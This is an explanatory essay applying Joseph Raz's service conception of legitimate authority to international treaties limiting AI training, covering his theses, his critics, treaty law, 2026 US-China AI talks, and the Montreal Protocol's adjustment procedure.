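# Raz's service conception of authority and the legitimacy of AI treaties

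## Why a treaty's authority differs from its usefulness

The service conception of authority is a theory of when one party has the right to tell another what to do. Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a legal philosopher who taught at Oxford and Columbia, set it out most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an institution has legitimate authority over people when following its directives helps them act on the reasons they already have better than they would by relying on their own judgement. He called this condition the normal justification thesis.

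Raz wrote mainly about governments and their citizens. He did not apply his theory to agreements between states on artificial intelligence, so that application is an inference from it. It matters because many people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe want states to limit its development by treaty. Such a treaty could be useful to its parties without having any authority over them, and the difference would become apparent once a party's interests changed.

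### A breach that would pay

Suppose a state ratifies a treaty that bars developers on its territory from training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Three years later, a company asks for permission to run a single training job slightly above the limit. The government's own scientists examine the plan and conclude that the model would be harmless. Officials value the gain to the country at $20 billion. They estimate a one-in-ten chance that other parties would notice, which would cost the country $50 billion in lost trade and cooperation. The expected cost is therefore $5 billion, and the expected net gain from the breach is $15 billion. These figures are invented, but for any limit on a valuable technology, a similar calculation will at some point favor a breach.

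If the state's only reason to comply with the treaty is prudential, meaning that compliance serves its interests at the time, the government now has no reason to refuse the company. A breach serves the state's interests whenever the gain is larger than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Better concealment lowers the chance of detection, a forgiving trading partner lowers the penalty, and a technological race raises the gain. The other parties can make the same calculation, so they would have to keep checking whether compliance still served each partner's interests, regardless of what that partner had ratified.

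A defender of prudence can reply that these officials failed to consider the state's reputation and the risk that the whole treaty would unravel. This is a fair point, and a well-designed treaty might make breaches unprofitable for decades. But reputation matters least when a state commits a single hidden breach, and a larger penalty only raises the gain at which the prudential reason to comply disappears.

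A self-interested state also undercounts the harm that matters most here, because it ignores what falls on other countries. If the training run instead carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 billion. A state that would suffer 2 per cent of that would count only $2 billion, and the run would still be profitable for it. Most people would call it wrong to impose the other $98 billion of expected harm on foreigners, but it would be just as wrong if no state had ever signed a treaty.

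The first version of the case, with the apparently harmless run, is therefore the better test of authority. Neither self-interest nor any visible danger gives the government a reason to refuse the run. If the treaty has authority, the government still has a duty to refuse permission, because the limit gives it a content-independent reason, one that comes from who issued the directive rather than from the merits of what it requires. Refusing can make sense even when the government believes the run is safe, because its scientists may be wrong, and other governments with a promising laboratory will have confident scientists too.

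A treaty's authority does not guarantee that governments will obey it. A government may have a duty to comply and still approve the run. If it does, it acts wrongly, and the other parties have a grievance as well as a motive to raise the penalty.

Past compliance is poor evidence of which kind of reason states act on, because their conduct looks the same whenever the law and their interests coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* cites both the international lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all nations keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time and the doubts of Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who ask whether states comply because of the law or because the lawful course happened to suit them.

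### Directives, advice, threats and incentives

Foreigners can get a government to stop a training run without having authority over that government. For example, scientists on an international panel might report that the run is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* calls the source of such advice a theoretical authority, an expert who gives a layman reasons to believe something, which the layman may accept or not. A government that reads the report and remains unconvinced may be making a serious mistake, but it hasn't disobeyed anyone.

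A rival state might instead warn that it will cut off the supply of chips if the run goes ahead, or offer more chips if it does not. The threat makes the run less attractive and the offer makes forgoing it more attractive, but neither changes the government's duties. If the government finds another supplier, the threat no longer gives it a reason to stop. Export controls work in the same way. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. The rules may slow AI training in China by making computing power scarce there, but they don't put Beijing under any duty to train less.

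A directive from a legitimate authority changes what the recipient ought to do. If a treaty body (an institution that a treaty sets up to interpret, apply or revise its rules) has legitimate authority and orders a government to halt, the order is itself a reason to halt, even if the government doubts that the order is right.

Directives often come with penalties, and an AI treaty would probably need them, if only to assure willing parties that reluctant ones will comply too. These penalties reinforce a duty that exists without them. Raz illustrated this with an imaginary society of angels, who would still need law to guide their conduct even though nobody would have to threaten them.

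### The right to rule and the belief in it

A de facto authority is a body that claims a right to rule and whose subjects largely obey it. A treaty body would be one if almost every party followed its directives for many years. Thomas Hobbes and John Austin thought that reliable obedience to commands backed by sanctions was enough for this kind of authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority, most later theorists add that many of the subjects, or at least the officials, must believe the body has the right to rule. On either view, an observer could tell whether a treaty body has de facto authority by watching what states do and asking diplomats what they think.

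Raz and most philosophers use "legitimate authority" to mean a moral right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimate" descriptively, to mean that people believe an authority has such a right. Many arguments about whether an institution is legitimate go wrong because one side means the right and the other means the belief. Every foreign ministry in the world could be mistaken in believing that a treaty body had the right to set training limits, just as the subjects of many kings were mistaken about divine right. A newly elected government may also deny a treaty body's authority when its country is in fact under it.

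The phrase "right to rule" can also be too broad. In its weakest sense, it means only that some coercion is justified. The encyclopedia gives the example of an army that occupies a territory after a just war and may be justified in coercing the inhabitants, even though they may be justified in trying to escape. Similarly, a coalition of states might be justified in disabling a data centre to prevent an AI disaster, but it would not follow that the host state had ever had a duty to obey the coalition. For Raz, legitimate authority includes the power to impose duties on others by issuing directives.

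Those duties need not be owed to the authority itself. States that accept a training limit might owe their compliance to the people a catastrophe would harm, and the treaty body would only work out what that duty requires of each state.

### What makes a treaty binding in law

International lawyers have their own account of when a state is under an obligation. Most of it is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Lawyers generally take the convention to reflect customary law, so its main rules also apply to states that never ratified it, such as the United States.

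A state usually signs a treaty first. Signing expresses support for the text and, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It does not yet oblige the state to carry out the treaty's provisions. The state formally consents to do that by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty then has to enter into force, which typically happens once a set number of states have ratified it. From then on, Article 26 requires the parties to perform the treaty in good faith, a rule lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for states that have not consented to it.

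Leaving a treaty is different from breaking its rules. Many treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. Others do not allow withdrawal. States generally understand the United Nations Charter, for example, to exclude unilateral withdrawal. An exit clause would let the government in the opening case carry out its training run lawfully, but only after it had announced its withdrawal and kept to the limit until the notice period ended. It would therefore lose the secrecy that made the breach attractive.

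None of this settles whether the treaty has moral authority. Article 26 is itself part of the law of treaties, so it cannot explain why a state ought to obey that law. Those who make and apply law claim that its norms bind simply as law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on international law treats a claim to legitimate authority as inherent in law, but such a claim to authority can be false.

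Diplomats could openly negotiate a treaty, and parliaments could approve it, even though its limit rests on a measure of computation that no longer tracks danger. Developers would then give up large, harmless training runs and reach dangerous capabilities through small ones that the treaty permits. The treaty would be legally valid, but a government that followed it would follow its own reasons less well than one that used its own judgement, so on Raz's account the treaty would lack authority over that government on this matter. An informal limit between two governments, with nothing to ratify, could also have authority without legal force if it helped both of them to act on their reasons.

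Many lawyers would say that a treaty has authority, and is not merely useful, because states consented to it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice described consent, together with sovereignty, as "the very basis of international law". Even if that describes the law correctly, it doesn't explain why consent should create a moral duty, or how far that duty extends when the rules turn out badly.

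### AI pacts in late 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and has not entered into force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed the European Union and 20 states as signatories. The states included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

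The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. According to LexBlog, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 1 December 2026, it could not have entered into force before April 2027.

Governments have had reasons to sign the convention without ratifying it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press based on work by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, mentions the work of getting domestic approval and a wariness of international oversight that might limit a government's freedom to regulate while its competitors commit themselves more slowly. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but so far works mostly as a signal.

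Ratifying the convention would not bring the training limit in the opening case any closer. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover defence. It also excludes research and development, except where testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. The convention's treaty body, the Conference of the Parties, would produce findings and recommendations, which are nearer to advice than to directives.

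The United States and China have agreed to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, but they have no treaty. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might manage incident notification but did not expect comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other.

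The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no text for either side to ratify. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

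An incident channel and an understanding about military decisions do not limit the training of AI models. They could still raise the problem of the opening case on a small scale, because a government that has had an embarrassing accident may benefit from not reporting it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement between the US government and six technology companies, not a pact between states. They signed it on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

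### The questions in order

Whether a stronger pact could have authority over the states that joined it depends on several questions, which someone judging a treaty would take in this order:

1. Who issues the directives: the parties together, through the text they adopted, or a treaty body that interprets and revises it?
2. Whom do the directives bind: the state, the government of the day, or the companies that train the models?
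3. What reasons do those subjects already have, and would they act on them better by following the directives than by deciding each case themselves?
4. On which matters is it more important that a state decide for itself than that it decide correctly?
5. What must a state be able to check before it can reliably judge whether the authority is legitimate?
6. Can a state have a duty to obey without having consented, and if it can, what does its consent add?

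## Raz's test for legitimate authority

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz introduces his view of authority in general with the case of two people who take a dispute they cannot settle to an arbitrator. She should decide on the considerations that already bear on the dispute, such as what each of them promised and who has paid for what. Once she has ruled, the two should act on her ruling and stop arguing from those considerations. A government with the right to rule does roughly the same for its citizens by working out what their reasons require and giving them the result to act on.

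Raz expressed this view in three theses. Hershovitz (2003) quotes all three in full in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* before arguing that Raz's test fails for governments.

### The three theses

The dependence thesis is about how an authority should reach its decisions. The authority's directives "should be based on reasons which already independently apply to the subjects". A transport ministry that sets a speed limit should therefore consider why people drive and the risk of fatal crashes, and should ignore any profit the limit would bring to the minister's family. The subjects' reasons include their duties to other people as well as their own interests. A soldier may have a reason to risk his life for his country, so an order that puts him in danger can still satisfy the thesis. An authority can also misjudge these reasons without losing its right to rule. Raz saw no point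 in an authority whose directives bind people only when correct.

Under the normal justification thesis, someone normally has the right to decide for another person if that person is "likely better to comply with" the reasons he already has by treating the directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Hershovitz would replace "comply" with "conform". In Raz's vocabulary, people comply with a reason only if they act for that reason, but they conform to it by doing what it requires, whatever their motive. If a patient takes the right pill because his doctor told him to, he conforms to his medical reasons without complying with them.

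Whether the condition holds depends on who the subject is. Hershovitz describes a patient who knows nothing about medicine and will clearly do better by following his doctor. A patient who is a doctor himself may do just as well alone. But even if he knows slightly more than the colleague treating him, his emotional involvement in his own illness may bias him, so he may do better by following his colleague's orders. A government could be in the same position if it badly wanted an AI model that its scientists knew more about than anyone else.

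According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive is a reason to do what it requires, but it is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons" and "should exclude and take the place of some of them". Court judgments work like this. After a court has ruled, the doctrine of *res judicata* bars the parties from suing again on the original claim. Raz thought this thesis followed from his other two. If an authority has already taken its subjects' reasons into account, a subject who adds the directive to those reasons counts them twice.

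### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Raz called reasons for or against an action first-order reasons. Rain, for example, is a reason to carry an umbrella, and a sore arm may be a reason not to. People usually decide what to do by weighing such reasons. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, for some other reason. The kind that matters for authority is the exclusionary reason, which Moore defines in *Requiem for a Concept* as "a reason not to act for certain reasons".

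Hershovitz gives the example of a baseball commissioner who supports the Milwaukee Brewers. His love of the team is a good reason to cheer for it, but his office gives him an exclusionary reason not to let that love affect his official decisions. He may still make a decision that helps the Brewers, as long as he makes it on other grounds.

Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, explains that for Raz an exclusionary reason prevails over the reasons it excludes because it is of a higher order, however strong those reasons may be. But it excludes only some reasons. An order to hold fire may exclude a soldier's opinion that this is a good moment to attack without excluding the fact that someone is about to shoot prisoners.

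Raz's discussion of soldiers shows why he thought that weighing reasons couldn't explain all of practical reasoning. A soldier who receives an order he believes to be wrong on the merits ordinarily treats the order as a reason not to act on that belief, rather than as one more consideration to weigh. According to Perry, Raz expected that if the soldier disobeyed and turned out to be right, his superior officer would feel torn, because the soldier did what the merits required but should not have acted on his own view of them.

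The soldier may still think the order is mistaken, and he may say so. Raz required only that he not act on that judgement. Likewise, a government under a treaty's authority could have its scientists keep studying whether the limit was too low, and argue for a higher one at the next meeting of the parties.

If someone asks a neighbour for help with the groceries, the request gives the neighbour a new reason to help, but both expect him to weigh it against whatever else he has to do. An order, by contrast, is supposed to settle the matter. It is a first-order reason to do the thing and also an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the considerations against doing it. Raz called this combination a protected reason. On his account, someone has legitimate authority over others if he can change their protected reasons by telling them what to do.

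### The two conditions Raz added later

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asked again what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He acknowledged that many readers had found his account too thin, and modified parts of it.

Raz later reworded the normal justification thesis to require that the subject conform better to its reasons if it intends to be guided by the authority's directives than if it does not. The 1986 version compared following directives with following one's own reasons directly. The newer wording allows a comparison with anything else the subject might do, including taking advice from somebody with no power to give orders.

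Raz also stated an independence condition, which requires that acting rightly on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaking agency might choose spouses better than people do, but that would not give it the authority to marry them off, because most people have good reason to choose for themselves even if they choose badly.

The knowability condition requires that subjects be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. A stranger in the woods might know exactly which mushrooms are poisonous, but he has no authority over walkers who cannot tell him from a crank, since they would follow him only by luck. Placani (2021) doubts that authorities can feasibly meet this condition. Both conditions raise special difficulties for states, which guard their independence and keep secrets from one another.

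### Drug rules and barbecues

Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, described three situations in which an ordinary citizen has a duty to obey a law. In the first, a worker uses tools that could injure passers-by. Government experts, whose judgement is much more reliable than his, have issued rules on which equipment to use and how to use it. He should follow their rules rather than his own judgement. Raz put pharmaceutical standards in the same category.

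Authority based on greater knowledge extends only to people who know less than the authority does. Raz wrote that if he were the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, the law would have no authority over him regarding their safety. He compared the law in such cases to a knowledgeable friend. A person can accept the friend's advice, study the problem himself or ask someone else who knows, so the law's authority varies between citizens.

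The exemption has limits. A leading pharmacologist may be biased about a drug she invented, in which case the regulator could still have authority over her on that drug's safety. Some drug rules also don't depend on superior knowledge. Nurses make fewer mistakes if every manufacturer prints the dose in the same place on the label, so a brilliant pharmacologist has as much reason as anyone to use the standard place.

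Raz's second situation is about coordination. Visitors to a beauty spot hold so many barbecues that they have already damaged it, and one more makes no difference. So each visitor, even if he cares about the countryside, has no reason to go without a barbecue. The government then bans barbecues except in a few places. The ban might reverse the trend, so each visitor now has a duty to obey it.

The officials can change what a large number of people expect of one another, even if they know no more about grass than the visitors do. Raz included cases in which people would gain by acting alike, such as driving on the same side of the road, and cases in which each person would gain by leaving the restraint to others. Perry notes that an authority can help by changing the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if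 everyone defects than if everyone cooperates.

A coordinating authority has to be effective, or at least likely to become so. In the same article, Raz discussed the legal philosopher John Finnis's example of farmers who pollute a river. A law might get them all to stop. But if everyone has forgotten the law ten years later, a farmer who obeys it alone will achieve nothing. If the law has worked, he should still conform to it, but Raz thought his reason would then be his neighbours' actual practice, not the law. A limit on AI training that most developers ignored would have the same weakness as the forgotten law if its only purpose were coordination.

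Raz also took into account that rules are crude, because lawmakers have to write rules that millions of people can understand and that officials can enforce without harassing anyone. Someone who understands the problem well may sometimes have reason to do more than the law requires, and occasionally part of a rule may give him no reason to act.

Some laws give decent people no new duty. People already have a duty not to commit murder, for example, and Raz said he would feel insulted by the suggestion that he refrained from it out of respect for the law. The law against murder is useful because it threatens people who ignore their moral duties and reassures everyone else. A treaty banning the deliberate release of a murderous AI system would be similar. But a numerical limit on training can create a new duty, because no government has a duty to stop at an exact figure until somebody has set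 it.

In Raz's third situation, a citizen opposes nuclear power and could block the roads to a construction site. The blockade would be illegal and would encourage other people to coerce the government. Raz thought the citizen had a duty not to do it, because it would weaken a reasonably just government that did a lot of good. He would have this duty even if the government was wrong about nuclear power and had no authority over him on that question. A foreign state might hold back for the same reason, and nobody would infer that the state was under the government's authority.

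By the same reasoning, a state that never joined an AI treaty could have a duty not to sabotage it, for example by hosting data centres for companies that wanted to escape the limit. This would not give the state a duty to obey the treaty body. Raz also pointed out that offences nobody discovers generally don't make a government less effective, so the duty not to sabotage would give a government only a modest reason to forbid an oversized training run that it expected to keep secret.

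### Twenty decisions

An invented example shows why Raz wanted directives to replace a subject's judgement. A subject faces 20 yes-or-no decisions and gets 12 right on its own, while the authority gets 16 right. They disagree on 8 decisions, and the authority is right on 6 of those. On the 12 where they agree, they are both right 10 times and both wrong twice.

Everything depends on how the subject handles the 8 disagreements.

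| What the subject does when it disagrees | Decisions right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Follows the authority all 8 times | 16 |
| Overrides the authority all 8 times | 12 |
| Overrides it in 4 cases picked at random | 14 on average |
| Overrides it in 4 cases that include both of its errors | 16 |
| Overrides it only in the 2 cases where it errs | 18 |

A subject that obeys only when it agrees gets 12 answers right, the same as it would without the authority. Each time it overrides the authority, it gains one right answer if it is correct and loses one if it is not. Overriding therefore helps only if the subject is right in more than half of the cases it picks. It is right in only 2 of the 8 disagreements.

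The score of 18 beats strict obedience. To reach it, the subject would have to distinguish the 2 disagreements in which the authority is wrong from the 6 in which the subject is wrong, even though it believes it is right in all 8.

### Whether to weigh directives as evidence

Several of Raz's critics thought a sensible subject would aim for something like that score of 18. The subject would treat a directive as evidence, often very good evidence, of what it ought to do, and would keep considering its other reasons.

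Hurd's *Challenging Authority* (1991) begins with a driver who stops at a red light at two in the morning, on an empty road with perfect visibility. If the light is only evidence that it would be dangerous to go, the driver has much better evidence in front of him. Hurd argues that reason requires people to act on the balance of reasons available to them, so it is irrational to obey a command that requires acting against that balance. She concludes that authority in Raz's sense is incoherent and that laws have at most theoretical authority, the kind an expert adviser has.

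Perry does not go as far. He credits Raz with showing that following an authority can be rational, and he interprets exclusion as a strategy for people who are uncertain what their reasons require. But he also proposes other strategies, based on further kinds of second-order reason that let people keep considering the underlying reasons. He finds these mainly in institutions, above all in the reasoning of common-law judges. A judge might follow an earlier decision that she thinks is slightly wrong but depart from one that she is convinced is badly wrong. The legal philosopher Donald Regan took a view closer to Hurd's and treated directives as indicators of what a person's other reasons require.

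In the example of the 20 decisions, this dispute makes no difference to the subject's score if she knows the overall record but nothing that distinguishes one disagreement from another. A directive is then three times as likely to be right as her contrary opinion. If she weighs the evidence properly, she will follow the directive in all 8 disagreements and score 16, the same as someone who excludes her own opinion from the start.

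The two methods give different results when the subject has some further sign of who is right, such as a feeling of certainty. If it feels certain in both cases where it is right and in only 1 of the 6 where it is wrong, it should override the authority in those 3 cases, which raises its score from 16 to 17. If it also feels certain in 2 more of the cases where it is wrong, overriding whenever it feels certain lowers its score to 15. Overriding raises the score only if the subject is more than three times as likely to feel certain when it is right as when it is wrong.

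Raz had replied to this kind of proposal in *The Morality of Freedom*. He imagined someone who first makes up his own mind and then, wherever he and the authority disagree, gives the authority's side some extra weight. Where this changes his mind, his error rate falls to the authority's, but in the remaining disagreements he still acts on his own judgement and makes more mistakes than the authority would. Unless he has other information, he can match the authority's record only by letting its judgement replace his own completely.

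Raz had a different answer for someone who does have other information. If, like the pharmacologist, he can identify a class of cases in which he does better than the authority, he has shown that the authority lacks legitimacy over him in that class. He can then decide those cases for himself without giving up the pre-emption thesis for the others.

This answer removes much of the disagreement, since Raz and his critics would often tell the same subject to do the same thing. They still differ over a subject who realizes only while making a particular decision that he feels sure. Perry's strategy could allow him to act on that feeling, whereas Raz would ask whether people in his position who feel equally sure are usually right. Raz's question is the better one to ask about a government considering a profitable training run, because the government has a strong motive to feel sure.

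Raz left open whether a clearly wrong directive is binding, and he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see the mistake at a glance, even though it may be tiny. Another total may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the whole sum. A subject can set aside clear mistakes without reconsidering everything the authority considered. If one of the authority's 2 errors were clear in this sense, the subject could override only that directive and score 17. To look for large mistakes that are not clear, the subject would have to redo the authority's work each time, with the same limited judgement that gave it a reason to follow the authority.

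The charge of double counting is a weaker objection to Raz's critics than his argument from error rates. It applies to someone who counts a drug regulator's order as a reason in addition to the patients' lives that the regulator has already considered. A careful evidence theorist avoids this by using the order to revise her estimate of how many lives are at risk, then counting those lives once.

The barbecue ban is harder to explain if directives are only evidence. According to Hurd, an expert's statement leaves people with the reasons they already had. But the ban gave visitors a reason to give up barbecues that they did not have before. Hurd could reply that the ban is evidence of how other visitors will behave, and Raz's own remarks about the river suggest that the reason depends largely on other people's behaviour. Still, Raz's account explains why a visitor who thinks that the government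 should have put the permitted barbecues on the other side of the lake has a reason not to act on that opinion, even if he is right.

Regan also objected that even if Raz was broadly right about when people should follow an authority, it may not follow that they have a duty to. Perry found this persuasive. A man who ignores good medical advice about his own knee is foolish, but it would be odd to say that he has violated a duty. In *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of “Obey”* (published online by Cambridge University Press in 2015), Regan remarked that his view and Raz's look very similar against the whole range of political philosophy, though they still found much to disagree about.

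Raz's best answer comes from his account of duty. As Perry reports it, an action is a duty if an exclusionary rule requires it and the rule applies to people whether or not it helps them achieve their own goals. The man with the bad knee can give up the goal of walking comfortably, but the worker with the dangerous tools cannot give up his reason to avoid injuring passers-by. If the safety rules help him act on that reason, it makes sense to say he has a duty to follow them. An AI treaty would need to rest on reasons like the worker's. If its limits only helped a state pursue its own prosperity, a state that ignored them might be unwise without having wronged anyone.

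### The expert dictator

A dictator could satisfy the normal justification thesis. Suppose he understands economics, medicine and engineering better than any of his subjects, isn't corrupt and issues sensible directives. His subjects would act on their reasons better by following him than by deciding for themselves, so he would seem to have legitimate authority over them even though they have no say in his decisions. Hershovitz thinks this result is wrong. In his view, Raz's test leaves out what makes a democratic government legitimate, because legitimacy depends on how a government reaches its decisions as well as on how good they are.

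The independence condition, which Raz stated three years after Hershovitz's article, gives a partial answer. Under this condition, the dictator has no authority over matters that people should decide for themselves. But he could still have authority over drug standards or tax rates, which no individual could sensibly decide alone. Those are the matters on which citizens of a democracy expect a vote.

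Daniel Viehoff replied differently in *Procedure and Outcome in the Justification of Authority* (2011). He argued that the reasons subjects already have can include reasons to follow a fair procedure. People who live together may have a reason to settle their common affairs in a way that treats them as equals. They act on that reason by following the result of a fair vote, but not by following a dictator, however clever he is. The dictator may therefore fail the normal justification thesis once all of his subjects' reasons are counted.

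This is a good reply, but it makes the test harder to apply, because someone has to judge how much fairness matters compared with getting the answer right, and that balance may vary between decisions. In an epidemic, a dictator who could save a million lives might still pass the test on quarantine rules. Supporters of an AI treaty would face the same difficulty if a few powerful states wrote its limits alone. Even if the limits were technically excellent, the excluded states could have a reason of fairness not to treat them as binding. Whether that reason was decisive would depend partly on how much safer the limits made those states.

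## Who issues the directives and which states they bind

The arbitrator, the doctor and the transport ministry in the earlier examples are all separate from the people they direct. A treaty has no obvious equivalent. Governments that are legal equals agree on a text and promise to follow it, much as two neighbours might agree not to play music after midnight. That agreement gives each neighbour a duty to the other but no right to rule the other.

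According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model of a promise or contract fits some treaties better than others, though it might seem a better model for treaties in general than legitimate rule. In a contract treaty, states exchange benefits, as when one supplies chips and another minerals. In a law-making treaty, they try to create new rules for the world. A treaty that set a general limit on AI training would be a law-making treaty.

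That wider purpose does not create anyone to issue directives, but an authority can be made up of its own subjects. The owners of the flats in a building may meet to vote on rules for the stairwell. No owner can give orders to another, yet the meeting can give orders to all of them, including those who voted against the rule. Equal states could be under the authority of their joint decisions in the same way. A treaty between only two states is a harder case. If every decision needs the agreement of both, neither can outvote the other, and the treaty looks much more like a pair of promises.

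### International law, the treaty's rules and the treaty body

Someone who says a state must obey an AI treaty could be attributing authority to international law as a whole, to the rules in the treaty's text, or to the treaty body.

International law as a whole could require very little about AI. Much of it is customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as law, and no custom limits the size of the training runs a government may permit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, custom comes from the converging practice of many separate states, so it involves no claim to rule of the kind a king or legislature makes.

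International law requires states to keep their treaties, but that rule does not give every AI treaty authority, because it covers foolish treaties as well as sensible ones. Raz assessed authority matter by matter, so the law on the use of force could have authority over a state while trade law had none. Someone judging an AI treaty therefore has to look at what that treaty requires.

The United Nations Security Council could give orders about AI without a new treaty. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can make decisions that bind every UN member. If it found that a training run threatened international peace, it could order the host state to stop the run. But most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are among the five permanent members that can veto such a decision, so the Council could not order either country to stop a run over its objection.

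A treaty's rules could command much more, such as a numerical limit on training, government licensing of large data centres and a right of entry for inspectors. The parties issue these rules together when they adopt the text. Whether the rules have authority is a separate question from whether the conference that wrote them does. Besson (2009), in *The Authority of International Law*, warns against conflating laws with the institutions that make them, and refers to Raz's remark that an illegitimate institution may produce legitimate laws. Other states might therefore do best to follow a good limit that a few powerful states wrote alone, without having a duty to obey those states' later decisions.

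Written rules go out of date, however, for example when the amount of computation used to train a model no longer indicates how dangerous it is. They also need interpreting. Suppose a treaty limits the computation used in "a single training run", and a company divides one large job among data centres in five countries, staying below the limit in each. Each host government will be tempted to count the job as five runs.

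A treaty body could settle that dispute, revise the figure and order a government to halt a particular run. Of the candidates, it most resembles Raz's arbitrator. Raz was open to such bodies. According to the encyclopedia, in a late work from 2019 he shared Kant's doubts about world government but thought there might be a better alternative to it than a world of sovereign states. Under that alternative, states would remain relatively sovereign, but international organisations would issue regulations that bound them.

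How much authority a treaty body could have depends on the kind of question it decides. Krehoff (2011), in *The Legitimacy of International Legal Institutions*, applies Raz's test to bodies such as the World Trade Organisation and the International Criminal Court. He finds it easy to see how a political authority could be legitimate on technical questions, meaning those about how to achieve a goal. Authority over the goals themselves is much harder to justify, because it would require moral experts whom other people could identify. He concludes that, except in unusual circumstances, people have the right to decide on overall goals for themselves.

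A limit on AI training mixes the two kinds of question. Suppose experts estimate that a higher limit would add a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and bring several new medicines to patients five years sooner. Estimating those effects is a technical task, but computer scientists have no special skill at deciding whether the medicines are worth the risk. The parties could decide how much risk to accept and leave the treaty body to work out the corresponding limit. The body could then have authority over the limit but not over the amount of risk.

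Even on technical questions, knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions. The encyclopedia cites a study of the International Court of Justice which found that the positions judges take in disputes align very closely with their home states' votes in the UN General Assembly. Experts on an AI treaty body might be just as loyal to their home states. A panel drawn mostly from other countries would not share a government's eagerness to approve a training run by its own leading company, but members from rival countries might be eager to stop it. The government would do better by following the panel only if the panel's bias did less damage than its own.

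A good directive does not prove that whoever issued it had authority. Scherz's *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* discusses an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which a passenger takes charge in an emergency and shouts "All to the left!" The other passengers have a duty to coordinate to save lives, and her shout gives them a way to do so, so they have a reason to do as she says. Enoch thinks she has no authority at this stage but may gain it if the passengers settle into a practice of following her.

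An AI treaty body set up in a hurry after an accident could issue sensible limits without giving states a reason to obey it in particular. Suppose two groups of states each create a body, and both bodies announce equally sensible limits. A state outside both groups has good reason to restrain its developers, but no reason yet to obey one body rather than the other. If most countries with large data centres then joined the same body, other states could expect their rivals to keep that body's limit. This would strengthen its claim to authority, though Scherz thinks it would also need some kind of authorisation from its subjects.

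### Tightening the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states already agreed to let a majority of them tighten a treaty's limits for everyone. The protocol restricts the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every country has ratified it, according to a UN Environment Programme handbook (UNEP, 2018).

The parties can change the protocol's limits by a procedure called adjustment, which paragraph 9 of UNEP's *Article 2* sets out. The secretariat must send the parties a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties must base their decision on the protocol's regular assessments. They must make every effort to reach consensus. If they cannot, they may vote as a last resort, and the proposal then needs the support of all of the following:

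- two-thirds of the parties present and voting;
- a majority of the parties present and voting that qualify for special treatment as developing countries;
- a majority of the other parties present and voting.

The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and no party has to ratify it. Unless the parties decide otherwise, it enters into force six months after the treaty's depositary circulates it.

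Suppose 150 parties vote, of which 110 are developing countries in this sense and 40 are not. A proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. The developing countries make up more than two-thirds of the voters but could not pass it alone, and 20 of the other countries could block it.

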